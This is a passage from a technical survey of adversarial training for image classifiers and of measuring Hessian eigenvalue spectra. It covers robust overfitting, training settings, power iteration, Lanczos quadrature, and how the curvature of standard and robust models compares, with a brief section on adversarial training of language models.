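CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch (going through all of them once) takes 391 updates with batches of 128. Over 200 epochs, ordinary training needs about 78,000 forward-backward passes and ten-step PGD training about 860,000.

"Free" training uses a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the input. It updates the weights and the perturbation together, then repeats the batch so that the perturbation can grow. With eight repeats and an eighth of the epochs, it takes about as much compute as ordinary training. The drawback is that each perturbation is based on weights that have since changed. YOPO, another fast method, avoids most of the backward passes when searching for a perturbation by approximating the gradient from the network's first layer.

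One-step training usually combines FGSM with a random start. It takes about twice as much compute as ordinary training and can do nearly as well as PGD training at small perturbation budgets. However, it risks catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to PGD suddenly collapses.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Adversarially trained image classifiers get worse on test images when training continues for longer, which rarely happens to ordinary classifiers. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and reduced the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the robust training loss kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every data set they tried. The table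 shows some of their results, converted from error rates to accuracies.

| Data set | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | L∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy. Choosing that epoch on the test set would inflate the model's reported accuracy, so Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and attacked those after each epoch. For a smaller network, a ResNet-18, this gave 53.1% robust test accuracy, compared with 53.3% at the epoch that scored best on the test set.

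Early stopping also changed the ranking of methods, because it accounted for most of the large improvement that TRADES appeared to make over PGD training. The TRADES paper reported 56.6% robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10. When Rice and colleagues ran the TRADES code to the end of the schedule, robust accuracy dropped to 49.4%. PGD training with the same architecture reached 57.7% against the same attack at its best epoch.

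Other standard remedies for overfitting did not replace early stopping. Rice and colleagues tuned each one on the ResNet-18.

| Remedy | Final robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| Weight decay (shrinking the weights at each update) | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Cutout (masking a square of the image) | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and labels) | 50.9% | 53.7% |
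| Extra images with machine-made labels | 52.9% | 59.8% |

Wider networks had higher robust accuracy, but they also lost much of it between the best epoch and the last. The weights at those two epochs can differ greatly in robustness, so researchers who measure curvature should state which weights they used.

### Settings that change the result

The training budget should match the budget the model has to withstand. The digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues was at least as accurate at smaller budgets as at its training budget, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above it. A large budget also requires a large network. Their smallest digit classifiers gave the same answer for every image when trained with PGD. On CIFAR-10, making the network ten times wider raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%.

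The number of steps and the step size need to fit the budget. Seven steps of 2/255 cover a distance of 14/255, so from most random starts the search can reach either edge of the allowed range, which is 16/255 wide. Rice and colleagues used ten steps of the same size. Training doesn't need several restarts per batch, because each image gets a new random start each time it comes up. The final test should use a stronger attack than training did. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues had 50.0% accuracy under the seven-step attack used in training, but its accuracy was over four points lower under 20 steps.

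A single sharp reduction in the learning rate works best. Rice and colleagues tried several smoother schedules, but all of them gave lower peak robustness and still led to overfitting. Robustness peaks soon after the reduction, so ending training early can also limit overfitting. Wang and colleagues train for 40 epochs and first reduce the rate at epoch 35, which leaves only five epochs for robustness to decline.

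Weight decay needs more careful tuning than in ordinary training. Pang and colleagues reported in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) that a slightly different value could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points, enough to hide the benefit of a new method. They recommended 0.0005. Rice and colleagues found that weight decay prevented robust overfitting only at values so large that they limited the model's overall performance. Their paper gives the best coefficient as 0.005 in one place and 0.05 in another, so it is not safe to copy.

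Batch normalisation standardises each feature using a mean and variance, which come from the current batch in training mode and from running averages in evaluation mode. If the attack runs in training mode, changing one image affects the predictions for the others in the batch, and every attack step also updates the running averages with intermediate adversarial examples. Pang and colleagues recommended evaluation mode for the attack because it gave higher clean accuracy at similar robustness.

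Extra data brought the largest gain in Rice and colleagues' experiments. Adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier raised the best robust accuracy to 59.8%. Accuracy still varied by several points from one epoch to the next, so early stopping remained necessary. Many later models use generated images as the extra data.

### Fine-tuning pretrained models

Starting from a pretrained model is now a common way to shorten adversarial training. Wang and colleagues used a vision transformer pretrained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. After non-adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 96.26% on clean images and 0.00% under attack. They compared three ways of making it robust with PGD training on a single graphics card. The first updates every weight, the second, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, and the third, their own method, updates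 only the 5% of weights in the main layers that had the largest gradients during a trial epoch of adversarial training.

| Method | Weights trained | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Peak memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.2 million | 85.04% | 41.16% | 6.55 GiB | 4.9 hours |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 79.51% | 38.63% | 6.13 GiB | 7.1 hours |
| Sparse update | 3.1 million | 82.55% | 41.61% | 5.58 GiB | 4.8 hours |

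The sparse update saves memory but no time, because the attack still has to run through the whole network. LoRA is slower, presumably because its added matrices take part in every attack step. The sparse method's lead of 0.45 points over full training is within the sampling error, which is about half a point on 10,000 test images. Its lead over LoRA is more convincing and grows on the harder Tiny ImageNet data set, where the sparse method reaches 14.34%, LoRA 4.89% and full training 14.92%.

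When Wang and colleagues instead chose the 5% of weights by their gradients on clean images, accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 44.41% to 25.36%. Although pretraining on clean images saves epochs, all of these models are less robust than the ResNet-18 that Rice and colleagues trained from scratch, which reached about 53% accuracy against a ten-step attack.

### Language models

A prompt is a sequence of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attacker cannot move it slightly along a gradient. Searching over real text is slow because a typical search tries hundreds of candidate prompts at each of hundreds of steps. Researchers therefore often perturb numbers inside the model instead. The first layer turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and PGD can perturb it slightly, as it does pixels.

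The loss also has to change. The attack searches for a perturbation that makes a harmful answer more likely, and the weight update then makes that answer less likely and a refusal more likely. Another term, computed on ordinary requests, keeps the model from refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues trained models of two to seven billion parameters this way in 2024 and reported that the models also became harder to attack with real text. Latent adversarial training, from the same year, perturbs the activations of later layers instead.

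The perturbation budget is harder to interpret for text embeddings than for images. A perturbed embedding usually matches no real token, and replacing a word can move an embedding much further than the budget allows. Low loss within the budget therefore doesn't guarantee low loss on a rewritten prompt.

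## Computing the Hessian spectrum of a robust model

Software can find the eigenvalues of a network's weight Hessian without storing the matrix, and the same algorithms work for standard and robust models. The harder decisions are about the inputs to these algorithms, especially whether to use the clean or the adversarial loss.

### Hessian-vector products

The weight Hessian has one row and one column for every weight. Most of the networks that Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) studied in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* have at least ten million weights. With ten million weights, the matrix has 10¹⁴ entries and would take up 400 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Even for the ResNet-32 with 460,000 weights that they trained on CIFAR-10, it would take up about 850 gigabytes. The number of operations in standard eigenvalue routines also grows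 with the cube of the number of weights.

The algorithms below only need the product of the Hessian with a given vector v. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. If v stays constant, then

Hv = ∇θ(gᵀv)

The program first computes g and records the calculation. It then takes the dot product of g with v, which is a single number, and differentiates that number with respect to the weights. Barak Pearlmutter published this method in 1994.

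For example, the loss 1.5a² + ab + b² has two weights, a and b. Its gradient is (3a + b, a + 2b), and its Hessian has rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). For v = (1, 0), the dot product of the gradient and v is 3a + b, whose gradient is (3, 1). This is the first column of the Hessian, and the program computes it without computing the second column.

Multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes as much computation as one backpropagation of the gradient, according to *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019). The result has one entry per weight, so it takes up 40 megabytes for ten million weights. The Hessian of an average loss is the average of the Hessians for individual examples, so a program can process the data in batches and add up the results. An exact product therefore takes one pass over the whole data set.

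### Power iteration for the largest eigenvalues

Power iteration finds sharpness, the top eigenvalue, by repeated multiplication:

1. Draw a random vector v and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute Hv, and record vᵀHv as the current estimate of the eigenvalue.
3. Scale Hv to length 1 and use it as the new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate settles.

Each multiplication scales the component of v along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. The component with the largest eigenvalue grows fastest and eventually dominates. The table shows this for the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), whose largest eigenvalue is 3.618, starting from v = (1, 0).

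| Multiplications so far | Direction of v | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 3 |
| 1 | (3, 1) | 3.5 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 3.6 |
| 3 | (7, 4) | 3.615 |

Each step multiplies the error by the square of the ratio of the second eigenvalue to the first, here (1.382/3.618)², or about a seventh. If the second eigenvalue were 99% of the first, the error would shrink by only 2% per step. A program that stops when its estimate barely changes could then stop too early, because a change of 0.0001 would leave an error about fifty times as large.

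Deflation extends the method to further eigenvalues. Once the first eigenvector is known, the program removes the component of v along that eigenvector before and after every multiplication, and the iteration converges to the next eigenvalue. In the example, only one direction remains, and its eigenvalue is 1.382. In their 2018 study of batch size and robustness, Yao and colleagues computed the top 20 eigenvalues by power iteration, each to a relative error of 0.0001. Each additional eigenvalue requires its own run, and an error in one eigenvector carries over into the later ones.

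The estimate vᵀHv cannot exceed the true top eigenvalue, so stopping early can only underestimate sharpness. Power iteration also converges to the eigenvalue largest in absolute value, which may be negative. Ghorbani and colleagues found that large negative eigenvalues dominate the spectrum at the start of training and disappear within the first 1% of steps. The usual solution is to iterate on Hv + cv, which adds c to every eigenvalue, and then subtract c from the result.

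### Hutchinson's estimator for the trace

Hutchinson's estimator estimates the trace without computing eigenvectors. It draws a random vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 and computes vᵀHv. The off-diagonal entries of H enter with random signs and cancel on average, which leaves the sum of the diagonal. For the example matrix, v = (1, 1) gives 7 and v = (1, −1) gives 3, and their average is the exact trace, 5.

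*Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes drawing the entries of v from a normal distribution instead. The results then vary more. For the example matrix, the standard deviation of a single draw is 5.5, compared with 2 for random signs. The relative error is smaller in a large network, such as the one in the first section with a million weights, one eigenvalue of 50 and all the others at 0.001. One normal draw would typically miss the trace of its Hessian by 7%, and an average of 100 draws by 0.7%.

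Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss*, note that researchers often use the trace as a substitute for the top eigenvalue because it is easier to compute, and that it is a valid measure of sharpness when all eigenvalues are positive. Negative eigenvalues cancel positive ones in the trace. For a ResNet-18 at the end of training on ImageNet, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the positive eigenvalues summed to 0.449 and the negative ones to -0.434. The trace is the sum of these two totals, so it would make the network look almost perfectly flat. Ghorbani and colleagues suspect that the negative eigenvalues remain because the network cannot fit ImageNet exactly. Adversarially trained models often keep a sizeable training loss too, so their traces may be just as misleading.

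To avoid the cancellation that affects the trace, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, square the diagonal entries of the Hessian before averaging them. Their notation is inconsistent. The symbol for the measure indicates division by the number of weights, but the formula beside it divides by the square root of that number. For a network with ten million weights, the two readings differ by a factor of about 3,200. The measure also ignores off-diagonal entries. The 2×2 matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere has eigenvalues 1 and −1, but its trace and diagonal norm are both zero.

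Two traces together give an upper limit on sharpness. For a Hessian with D rows, let μ be the trace divided by D, and let σ² be the trace of H² divided by D, minus μ². The bound that Omae and colleagues use is

λ₁ ≤ μ + √(D − 1) · σ

The bound has an explicit formula for small networks, but it can be estimated for any network using random vectors v, since the trace of H² is the average squared length of Hv. The bound is exact for the example matrix, at 3.618, and nearly exact for the million-weight network with one outlier. But with ten outliers at 50, it rises to 158, about three times the true value.

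### Lanczos quadrature for the whole spectrum

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates the density of all the eigenvalues, that is, what share of them lies near each value. It proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random vector of length 1.
2. Multiply the latest vector by H, remove the parts that lie along all earlier vectors, and scale the rest to length 1. Do this m times.
3. Build a small table T with m rows and columns from the same products. Its entry in row i and column j is vᵢᵀHvⱼ.
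4. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of T with an ordinary routine. Each eigenvalue of T marks a position in the spectrum, and the square of the first entry of its eigenvector is the share of eigenvalues to place there.
5. Replace each mark by a narrow bell curve, and average the result over k random starting vectors.

Two steps from the start (1, 0) reproduce the example matrix, so T has its exact eigenvalues, 3.618 and 1.382. Their shares are 0.724 and 0.276, although each should be one half. Starting from (0, 1) swaps the shares, and the average of both runs is correct. This is why the method needs random starts. The eigenvalues at the edge of the spectrum usually converge first, so the largest eigenvalue of T is also a good estimate of sharpness.

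Ghorbani and colleagues tested the method on a 15,910-weight network for recognizing handwritten digits, which is small enough to compute every eigenvalue exactly. With 90 steps and ten starts, the total area between the estimated and exact density curves was 0.0012, compared with an area of 1 under each curve. Their bell curves had a standard deviation of about 0.003, so the method blurred any finer detail. Their error bound shrinks as the number of weights grows, so a large network needs few starts. Removing each new vector's parts along all earlier vectors keeps rounding errors from spoiling the result, but the program has to store those vectors, which take up 3.6 gigabytes for 90 steps and ten million weights.

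| Method | Result | Hessian-vector products |
|---|---|---|
| Power iteration | Top eigenvalue, then others one at a time | One per step, from a few to several hundred per eigenvalue |
| Hutchinson's estimator | Trace | One per random vector |
| Lanczos quadrature | Density of all eigenvalues | m per random start, with m = 90 in Ghorbani and colleagues |

For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a single Lanczos start took about half as long as training the network. Measurements on a subset of the images require much less computation but can be biased.

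PyHessian is an open-source package that implements all three methods, and Ghorbani and colleagues also released their code. The user supplies the model, the loss function and the data, as the sample program in *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* shows. PyHessian does not run an attack, so if it is given a robust model and the ordinary training images, it measures the curvature of the clean loss.

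Two groups can get different results even when their algorithms are accurate. Ghorbani and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both measured the Hessian spectrum of a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with and without residual connections, which let a signal skip layers. Ghorbani and colleagues found that removing the connections moved all eigenvalues towards zero. In 2019, Yao and colleagues found that removing them slightly raised the trace and the top eigenvalue. Both groups used Lanczos quadrature, so the disagreement probably comes from how they trained the networks or the point at which they measured them.

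### Clean loss or adversarial loss

The clean loss is the simpler choice for a robust model because it uses the same images for every model and requires no attack settings. But adversarial training does not minimise the clean loss, so the gradient of that loss need not be zero at the trained weights. A small change in the weights may then affect the clean loss mainly through the gradient, with the Hessian describing only the smaller part of the effect.

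Adversarial training is meant to reduce the adversarial loss. To measure the curvature of this loss, researchers usually hold the adversarial examples fixed. Feng and Paudice call this standard practice and list six earlier papers that follow it, published between 2018 and 2026. Generating the examples with a ten-step attack adds about ten passes over the data, which is little compared with 90 Hessian-vector products. The examples must stay fixed because all three algorithms assume that every product uses the same matrix, and running a new attack from a random start before each product would change the matrix slightly.

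Since each model produces its own adversarial examples, measuring two models this way evaluates them on different data. Reporting the spectrum for both losses makes it easier to see whether a difference comes from the weights or the examples.

### What fixed examples leave out

A real attacker would respond to a change in the weights by choosing a new worst input. Let g(θ, x) be the loss on one image when the attacker chooses the input x, let x*(θ) be the worst allowed input, and let φ(θ) be the loss there. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of φ is the weight gradient of g with x* held fixed. The theorem covers only the first derivative. Differentiating once more brings the movement of x* back in:

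∇²φ = ∂θθ g + (∂θx g)(dx*/dθ)

The first term is the Hessian for fixed examples. Suppose the worst input lies inside the allowed region, at a smooth maximum. The slope ∂x g is zero there, and it must remain zero as the weights change and x* follows:

∂xθ g + (∂xx g)(dx*/dθ) = 0

Solving for dx*/dθ and substituting gives

∇²φ = ∂θθ g − (∂θx g)(∂xx g)⁻¹(∂xθ g)

*Finding Second-Order Stationary Points in Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2021) contains the same derivation. At a strict maximum, all eigenvalues of ∂xx g are negative. The second term, including its minus sign, is therefore positive semidefinite, so it adds curvature or leaves it unchanged in every direction. Holding the examples fixed underestimates the curvature of the adversarial loss because it ignores the extra loss an attacker can cause by adapting.

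The error can even change the sign. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Newton-type Methods for Minimax Optimization*, give an example that, with a weight θ and an attacker's change δ, reads

f(θ, δ) = −3θ² + θδ² − δ² + 4θδ

At θ = 0, the attacker's best nearby choice is δ = 0. The true curvature there is 2, so θ = 0 is a minimum. This curvature is the sum of −6, the second derivative in θ with δ fixed at 0, and 4 × 4/2 = 8, which accounts for the change in the attacker's best δ as θ moves. Without the second term, θ = 0 would look like a maximum. Moving θ to 0.1 confirms that it is a minimum. With δ still at 0, f falls to −0.03, but the attacker's best response is now δ = 0.22, which raises f to 0.014, above its value at θ = 0.

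At an interior maximum, the formula removes the need to differentiate through the attack. Zhang and colleagues compute similar expressions with Hessian-vector products and the conjugate gradient method, which solves the linear system for (∂xx g)⁻¹ iteratively. Each product with the full Hessian then takes perhaps a dozen ordinary products. They tested their algorithms on generative networks, however. With image classifiers, many changes to an image barely affect the loss, so ∂xx g may have eigenvalues of zero and no inverse. *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* (2023) uses a pseudo-inverse in that case, but its test for a minimum then covers only some directions in the weights.

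Smooth interior maxima may also be rare. In 2018, Yao and colleagues proved that, almost everywhere, the input Hessian of a ReLU network has no negative eigenvalues, which rules out a strict smooth maximum inside the region. Such a maximum can occur if the network uses smooth activations, or if the attack penalizes distance instead of imposing a hard limit on it. Zhang and colleagues consider the penalty γ‖x′ − x‖², which makes the maximum strict when γ is large enough. A larger penalty also restricts the attacker's response, so the missing term shrinks.

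An L∞ attack often ends at a corner of the allowed box, with every pixel at the edge of its range. If the loss is still increasing toward the edge at every pixel, a small change in the weights leaves the worst input at the same corner, so the missing term is zero. In the one-weight model that illustrated Danskin's theorem, the worst input stays at 0.6 when θ moves slightly away from 3, and both ways of measuring give a second derivative of 0.72. Holding the example fixed misses only the kinks, where another corner becomes the worst one. If an attack has converged with some pixels strictly inside their range, the formula for interior maxima applies only to those pixels.

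An L2 attack behaves differently because its allowed region is a ball without corners, so a worst input on the surface usually moves along it as the weights change. For a linear classifier with weights θ = (3, 4) and a loss equal to minus the margin, the worst change of length ε points directly against the weights and adds ε‖θ‖ to the loss. If the adversarial example is held fixed, the loss is linear in the weights and its Hessian is zero. But the worst change turns with the weight vector, so the true curvature at right angles to θ is ε/‖θ‖, or 0.1 for ε = 0.5. Under an L∞ attack, holding the example fixed would give the correct Hessian for this model.

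For general networks, *Optimality Conditions for Constrained Minimax Optimization* (2020) derives how the worst input moves by differentiating the equations that define a maximum on a constrained region. *Stability for Constrained Minimax Optimization* (2021) states conditions under which the second derivative exists, including that the maximum be strict to second order.

A simple check avoids these formulas. Move the weights a small distance h along the top eigenvector in both directions, run the attack again at each point, and compute

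[φ(θ + hu) − 2φ(θ) + φ(θ − hu)] / h²

If the result is clearly larger than the eigenvalue for fixed examples, the attacker's response matters. A kink between the three points will also raise the result. The step must be large enough for the change in loss to exceed the random variation between attacks.

### Images and batch normalisation

On average, a small random batch overstates the sharpness of the full data set or at best matches it, because the top eigenvalue of an average can never exceed the average of the top eigenvalues. Suppose the Hessian for one image has curvature 10 along the first weight and none along the second, and the Hessian for another image has the reverse. Each has a top eigenvalue of 10, but their average has a top eigenvalue of 5. The trace has no such bias, and in this example it is 10 for each image and for their average. Two sharpness values are comparable only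 if they come from the same number of images. Ghorbani and colleagues avoid the problem by using the complete data set.

Both measurements should also use the same kind of images, because sharpness can be far higher on test images than on training images.

A trained network with batch normalisation can have different Hessian spectra in training and evaluation mode. In training mode, the mean and variance are computed from the batch, so each image no longer contributes separately to the loss, and both statistics change with the weights. In evaluation mode they stay constant. For example, suppose the network multiplies a feature by a positive weight w and then divides the result by its standard deviation. In training mode, doubling w also doubles the standard deviation, so the output stays the same and the loss has no curvature along w. In evaluation mode, the divisor is a stored number, so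 w affects the output and the curvature is usually not zero.

Ghorbani and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 twice, once with batch-normalization statistics from each batch and once with statistics from the whole data set. The second version had strong outliers in its spectrum and trained much more slowly, although the top eigenvalues of the two were roughly the same. Evaluation mode is usually better for measuring a finished model, because it describes the function the model computes in use. Training mode is more relevant to studying how training proceeds.

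### The same function with a different sharpness

Sharpness also depends on how the network represents its function. Consider a model that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, with loss ½(ab − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give zero loss and multiply every input by 1. The Hessian has diagonal entries b² and a² and off-diagonal entries 2ab − 1. At (1, 1), all four entries are 1 and the top eigenvalue is 2. At (10, 0.1), the diagonal entries are 0.01 and 100, the off-diagonal entries are 1, and the top eigenvalue is about 100.

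*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that the same is possible in any network with ReLU units. Multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, so the function stays the same if all weights in one layer are multiplied by α and those in the next layer are divided by α. The second derivatives within the first layer are then divided by α², and those within the second are multiplied by α². Any minimum whose Hessian is not zero can therefore be turned into an equivalent minimum with an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue. The trace grows too, and in deep networks many eigenvalues can become large at once.

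A rescaled model produces the same output as the original on every input, so its clean and robust accuracy are unchanged. A difference in sharpness between two robust models may therefore reflect only the sizes of their weights.

In 2018, Yao and colleagues replied that such rescaling does not happen when researchers keep the same model and change only the training settings. No training algorithm multiplies one layer by ten and divides the next by ten, but training settings do affect the size of the weights. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) argues that methods which shrink the weights, such as weight decay, should raise sharpness measured from the Hessian. With batch normalisation in training mode, halving the weights that feed into a normalised layer leaves the function unchanged but makes the curvature in those weights four times as large. Standard and adversarial training may well lead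 to weights of different sizes, and researchers often use a different weight decay for each. *Flatness is a False Friend* also points out that rescaling changes the gradient, and nobody concludes from this that gradient descent is useless. The Hessian is still meaningful, but raw comparisons between models are unsafe.

One remedy is to measure curvature for relative changes in the weights, by multiplying the entry of H in row i and column j by θᵢθⱼ. For the two models above, this turns every entry into 1, so both have a top eigenvalue of 2. Layer rescaling cancels out in the same way in any ReLU network. The algorithms only need to multiply the vector entry by entry with the weights before and after each Hessian-vector product. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a measure designed to stay the same when the network is reparameterized.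 Ghorbani and colleagues divide the top eigenvalue by the Kth largest, where K is the number of classes. That ratio stays the same if every eigenvalue is multiplied by the same factor, but not if the layers are rescaled by different factors.

Filter normalisation is a similar remedy for plots of the loss. The program draws a random direction in the weights and scales each filter's part of it to the length of that filter (the group of weights that produces one feature). Without this step, adding 0.1 to both weights of the two-weight model raises the loss to 0.02 at (1, 1) and to 0.52 at (10, 0.1). With it, both weights change by 10%, and the loss rises to 0.02 at both points. In *PyHessian*, Yao and colleagues warn that it is hard to draw conclusions from two directions when a model has millions. A plot therefore can't replace measuring the spectrum, though it can illustrate the result.

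### What to report with a spectrum

A reader can interpret or reproduce a spectrum only if the authors state the following:

- The loss, including whether it is clean or adversarial and whether it is cross-entropy or something else. Feng and Paudice, for example, use the mean squared error in their sharpness experiments. Authors should also say whether they average or sum over the images. Omae and colleagues sum, which would make every eigenvalue 50,000 times larger on the CIFAR-10 training set.
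- The data, including whether the images come from the training or the test set, and any random cropping or flipping.
- The attack, with its norm, budget, number of steps, step size and restarts, and whether the examples stayed fixed while the program computed the Hessian.
- The batch-normalisation mode, both for the attack and for the Hessian.
- The number of images, and the number of random vectors or iterations together with the stopping rule.
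- The weights, including the epoch they come from and any correction for their scale.

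## Comparing the spectra of standard and adversarially trained models

Published measurements disagree about how adversarial training affects the largest eigenvalues of the weight Hessian. Yao and colleagues (2018) found that it reduced them, while Liu and colleagues (2020) found that they grew with the attacker's budget. Both findings may be correct, because the two groups trained their networks differently and probably computed the Hessians of different losses.

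### Smaller eigenvalues after adversarial fine-tuning

Yao and colleagues gave two networks 100 epochs of ordinary training before starting adversarial training. One was LeNet, a small convolutional network, which they trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The other classified CIFAR-10 images and had four convolutional layers and no batch normalisation. Adversarial training then lasted 5 epochs on MNIST, with an L∞ budget of 0.1, and 10 epochs on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 0.02 (about 5/255).

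The fine-tuning was repeated with five attacks: FGSM, a ten-step version of FGSM, a single step of fixed L2 length along the gradient, and two second-order attacks, which multiply the gradient by the inverse of the input Hessian before taking a step. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 test images.

| Fine-tuned with | Clean | FGSM | FGSM, ten steps | L2 gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original network) | 79.46% | 15.25% | 4.46% | 12.37% |
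| FGSM | 71.82% | 63.05% | 63.44% | 57.68% |
| FGSM, ten steps | 71.14% | 63.32% | 63.88% | 58.25% |
| L2 gradient step | 63.52% | 59.33% | 59.73% | 57.35% |
| Second-order, L∞ | 74.34% | 47.65% | 43.95% | 38.45% |
| Second-order, L2 | 71.59% | 50.05% | 46.66% | 42.95% |

These attacked images are a weak test of robustness, because they all came from attacks on the original network. Ten-step FGSM is the stronger attack on that network, reducing its accuracy to 4.46%, yet the three networks fine-tuned with first-order attacks classify its images slightly more accurately than those from one-step FGSM. An attack using the fine-tuned networks' own gradients would probably have lowered their accuracy much further. The FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues also resisted FGSM but failed completely under PGD, so the figures above don't establish that any of these networks was robust.

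On MNIST, the fine-tuning reduced clean accuracy less, and sometimes not at all. FGSM training raised clean accuracy from 99.32% to 99.49% and accuracy on images produced by the L2 gradient step from 14.32% to 63.46%.

Yao and colleagues then used power iteration to compute the top 20 eigenvalues of the weight Hessian for the full training set, for 320 random training images and for a single image. The fine-tuned networks had noticeably smaller eigenvalues than the originals, regardless of the attack used in training. The paper plots the spectra but does not list the values. The caption of the CIFAR-10 plot names a different small network from the one in the text, so it is unclear which of the two the curves describe.

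As a second check, they moved the weights in a straight line from the original network to each fine-tuned one and plotted the loss along the way. The loss curved less at the fine-tuned end. This agrees with the eigenvalues, but a line covers only one of the many directions in which the weights can move.

On CIFAR-10, the top 20 eigenvalues were positive for the whole training set, as they should be near a minimum, but for one random image some were negative and the gradient was not zero. Training reduces the average loss, so the weights need not be at a minimum for any particular image. On MNIST, the original network had negative eigenvalues among its top 20 even for the average loss. Ordinary training had therefore ended at a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some directions, although the network classified more than 99% of the test digits correctly. Further training of any kind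 might have changed that spectrum.

### Kinks in the adversarial loss

Liu and colleagues began with a theoretical question: how much can the gradient of the adversarial loss change when the weights barely move? Let θ₁ and θ₂ be two nearby settings of the weights, each with its own worst input. The gradients at the two settings differ because the weights differ and because the worst inputs may differ. Suppose the weight gradient of the ordinary loss changes by at most L_θθ per unit of change in the weights, and by at most L_θx per unit of change in the input. Then

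‖∇L_ε(θ₁) − ∇L_ε(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_θθ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εL_θx

The factor 2ε is the greatest distance between two allowed inputs, which may lie on opposite sides of the clean input. As θ₂ approaches θ₁, the term with L_θθ shrinks to zero but 2εL_θx does not. The gradient can therefore jump by up to 2εL_θx between neighbouring weights, so no jump is possible when ε = 0.

ReLU networks violate the assumption behind this bound, since their gradients can jump even without an attack. Liu and colleagues handle them by adding two constants for those jumps. The part due to the attack still grows with ε.

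The example is a model with one weight θ, the input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). This is the logistic loss for an image labelled −1, so ordinary training pushes θ down without limit. An attacker who can change x by up to ε makes θx as large as possible by choosing 1 + ε if θ is positive and 1 − ε if θ is negative. At θ = 0, the slope of the loss is half the input, so it jumps from (1 − ε)/2 on the left to (1 + ε)/2 on the right. The table also gives the second derivative at θ = 0 with the input held fixed at 1 − ε or 1 + ε, which is a quarter of the input's square.

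| Budget ε | Slope to the left | Slope to the right | Second derivative, left input | Second derivative, right input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 1.21 |

The jump equals ε, exactly what the bound allows, because L_θx is ½ at θ = 0. With ε = 0.6, both slopes are positive. Gradient descent can cross the kink and keep lowering the loss, so a useful model still exists. With ε = 1.2, the slope changes sign at θ = 0, so the kink is the minimum. A model with θ = 0 multiplies every input by zero and so gives the same answer to all of them. The attacker can now turn the input 1 into −0.2, and no value of θ does better against this attack than a constant answer.

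Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for linear classifiers with three or more classes, where the best model is constant once the budget is large enough. Their proof does not apply to deep networks, but they saw related failures in them. Under large budgets, networks took longer to leave the region around their initial weights. Narrow networks sometimes ended up with a layer whose ReLU units all produced zero for every image, which blocks the gradient and makes the network's output constant.

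Kinks can also disturb training when a good linear classifier exists. Under an L∞ attack, the worst change to a pixel depends on the sign of its weight, so the loss has a kink wherever a weight passes through zero. Feng and Paudice prove that, for any positive attack budget and any length of training, there is a data set on which gradient descent with a constant step size stays a fixed distance above the lowest possible loss. On such data, the loss also goes up again infinitely often. The theorem concerns worst-case data sets and does not show how often ordinary data behave this way.

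In ordinary training the gradient shrinks towards zero, but for adversarial training the theory of Liu and colleagues only limits how often the gradient is large. Their proof implies that it exceeds γεL_θx in at most a share 4/(γ − 2)² of the steps of a long run, or about 6% for γ = 10. The paper gives the limit as 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4), which does not follow from the inequality it rearranges. An upper limit cannot show that large gradients occur, but in the CIFAR-10 experiments the gradient over the last 2,000 updates was close to zero in ordinary training and larger with each increase in the perturbation budget. A Hessian measured at the end of adversarial training therefore usually describes a point where the gradient of the adversarial loss is not zero.

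### Larger eigenvalues at larger budgets

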